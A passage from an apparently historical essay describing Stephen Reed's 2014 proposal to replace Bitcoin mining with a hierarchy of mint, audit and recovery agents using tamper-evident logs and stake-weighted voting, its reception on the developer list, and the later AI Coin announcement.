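Reed later designed a hierarchy of agents with inspections of this kind, but for processing payments. His 2014 paper cites neither Albus nor Texai, so it is evidence of how he thought about controlling agents by then rather than a later version of the Texai plan.

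Computers on the Bitcoin network compete through heavy computation to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, the blockchain. Reed wanted to replace this competition with a single "mint" agent that would add a block every ten minutes. A single mint is an obvious target for attack, and its failure would stop the whole system. He therefore proposed to move the mint from one computer to another on a schedule and to surround it with other agents, each with a fixed role.

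A configuration agent selects the best-equipped computers, perhaps 100 of them, as the backbone of the network and schedules which will host each role. A reward agent pays the owners. An audit agent investigates discrepancies, checks every full node's copy of the blockchain at random times each day, and can ban computers that misbehave. If the mint produces a defective block, a recovery agent can undo it and have a backup mint make a replacement.

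The checks rely on tamper-evident logs, which nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Every computer runs the same software and logs its inputs, operations and outputs. Suppose Alice pays Bob. The mint logs her payment and immediately sends her a digital fingerprint of its log, so it can't later deny having received the payment. Alice and Bob then build the next block themselves from the same transactions. If their block differs from the mint's, they report it to the audit agent. Any computer can also replay another's log to check whether the same inputs produce the same outputs.

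When the computers disagree, they vote, and each computer's vote counts in proportion to the bitcoin its owner has offered as a stake. A large enough vote disconnects the offending computer. According to Reed, the system would keep working correctly as long as fewer than half of the computers were faulty, compared with a third for earlier methods without such logs. People elected to a non-profit organisation would decide how to divide the rewards and settle other policy questions. The computers on the network would elect them, again with votes weighted by stake.

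This design deals with some of the weaknesses of a simple tree. Each ordinary computer connects to three backbone computers, two as backups, so the loss of one doesn't cut off a branch. A message to the mint and back takes six steps, and each extra ring of backbone computers would add only two. The identical software remains a risk, because a bug in it would affect the mint, the auditors and the backups.

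The checks would be much harder to apply to AGI. An auditor can replay the mint's work because Bitcoin's rules determine which blocks are valid, but no such rules determine which supplier a workshop should choose. An auditor in Texai would therefore need good judgment, and something would have to check the auditor. The question of who controls the top also remains, since the owners with the largest stakes have the most say in electing the people who set policy.

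Reed (2014) called the design "half-baked" when he announced it to Bitcoin's developers in *Bitcoin Cooperative Proof-of-Stake whitpaper*, because he had not yet written the code. A list member posting as Odinn Cyberguerrilla complained that banning "misbehaving nodes" sounded more like a moral solution than a mathematical one, and might lead the network to exclude certain groups. This worry is reasonable for any system of automated audits, since somebody has to define misbehaviour before an agent can punish it.

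Reed hoped to convert Bitcoin itself to the design in early 2016, after a year of public testing, but only if users and businesses widely accepted the change. Benjamin Cordes replied in the same thread that Bitcoin would never change so drastically and suggested that Reed launch his own currency. Bitcoin did not adopt the design.

In March 2015, Reed told the developers that AI Coin, a currency that embodied the principles of his paper, would launch on 27 April (Reed 2015). AI Coin kept the paper's replayed logs but dropped staking, and its computers took turns creating blocks. The paper gave people little part in running the network, but in AI Coin a person would oversee the software agents that ran the network. It is unclear whether AI Coin launched, or whether its logs ever exposed a faulty computer.
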